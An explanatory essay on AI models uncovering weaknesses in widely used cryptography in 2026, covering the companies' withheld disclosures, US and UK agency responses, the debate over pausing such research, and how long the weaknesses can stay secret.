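In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

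On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They did not name the algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

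Project Glasswing had kept a model from the public while telling software maintainers about the flaws it found. Here the companies withheld the results too. This hinders repairs less than it would with software, because a bank can replace an algorithm without knowing what is wrong with it, while a software maintainer has to understand a flaw to fix it. But the bank has to act on a warning it can't check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written about the July attacks, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code. A more subtle speed-up may need a formal proof, and experts to confirm that the proof covers the right claim. Outsiders can't run the code or examine a proof for the December findings.

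On 2 December, the three main US agencies for cyber policy and defence (ONCD, NSA and CISA) gave some confirmation, saying in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

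The two messages are compatible. In its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A file that has to stay secret for ten years may be at risk now even if nobody can decrypt it today, and changing the algorithm next year won't protect copies already stolen.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more reassuring. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems to it, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

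Others who had been briefed sounded more alarmed. Tsai also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both views could be right, because a weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave the attack infeasible.

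### Whether to slow the research

The NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the research itself. According to a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency later disputed that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December).

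A pause would limit how many people know about a weakness and could leak it. But it would also put an agency that intercepts communications in charge of research into how to break them. The NSA has a duty to protect American systems, but it could also gain from a weakness that stays secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". As with the June order against Fable 5, the public has no published rule to judge it by.

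*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in publishing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back details while experts assess a threat and prepare a response. She says that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of people openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

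Her case against a pause is strong because the weaknesses exist whether or not American companies look for them. If the companies had stopped looking a year earlier, governments would have had less reason to hurry, and a rival might have found the weaknesses first. A pause might still help by delaying rivals who learn from American work or steal it, but only if organisations replace the weak algorithms in the meantime, and they are more likely to do that once someone has found a problem.

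The timing also favours continuing. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them before relying on them. Green added the condition that AI doesn't end up undermining all the hard problems that cryptographers depend on.

### How long the secret can last

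If only one company had found a weakness, it might have been lucky or had an unusual method. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, it is more likely that any developer with a similar model could do the same. Suppose each outside group with such a model has a 10% chance per month of finding a usable weakness. The companies then have a 28% chance of still being ahead after a year if there is one such group (0.9^12), and about a 2% chance if there are three (0.9^36).

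Anthropic and OpenAI do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, but the weaknesses look hard to keep secret either way. If they found the same ones, capable models probably tend to find them, and the next developer's may too. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find, and a rival needs only one.

The two discoveries may be less independent than they seem. The companies read the same published mathematics and train their models in similar ways, so a Chinese developer or a foreign intelligence service might take longer. The companies also withheld the dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries came days or months apart. But the announcement gives rivals a clue, because they now know that current AI can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography and which standards they can ignore.

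The companies' plans suggest that they don't expect to stay ahead for long. Both have brought forward the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish the most important systems earlier. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will have to distinguish code-breaking from ordinary mathematics, and they won't bind other developers.

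Most organisations will move more slowly than two AI companies, and the new algorithms may turn out to have weaknesses of their own. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore advises organisations to build in agility during the change, so that they can replace an algorithm again without rebuilding everything around it.
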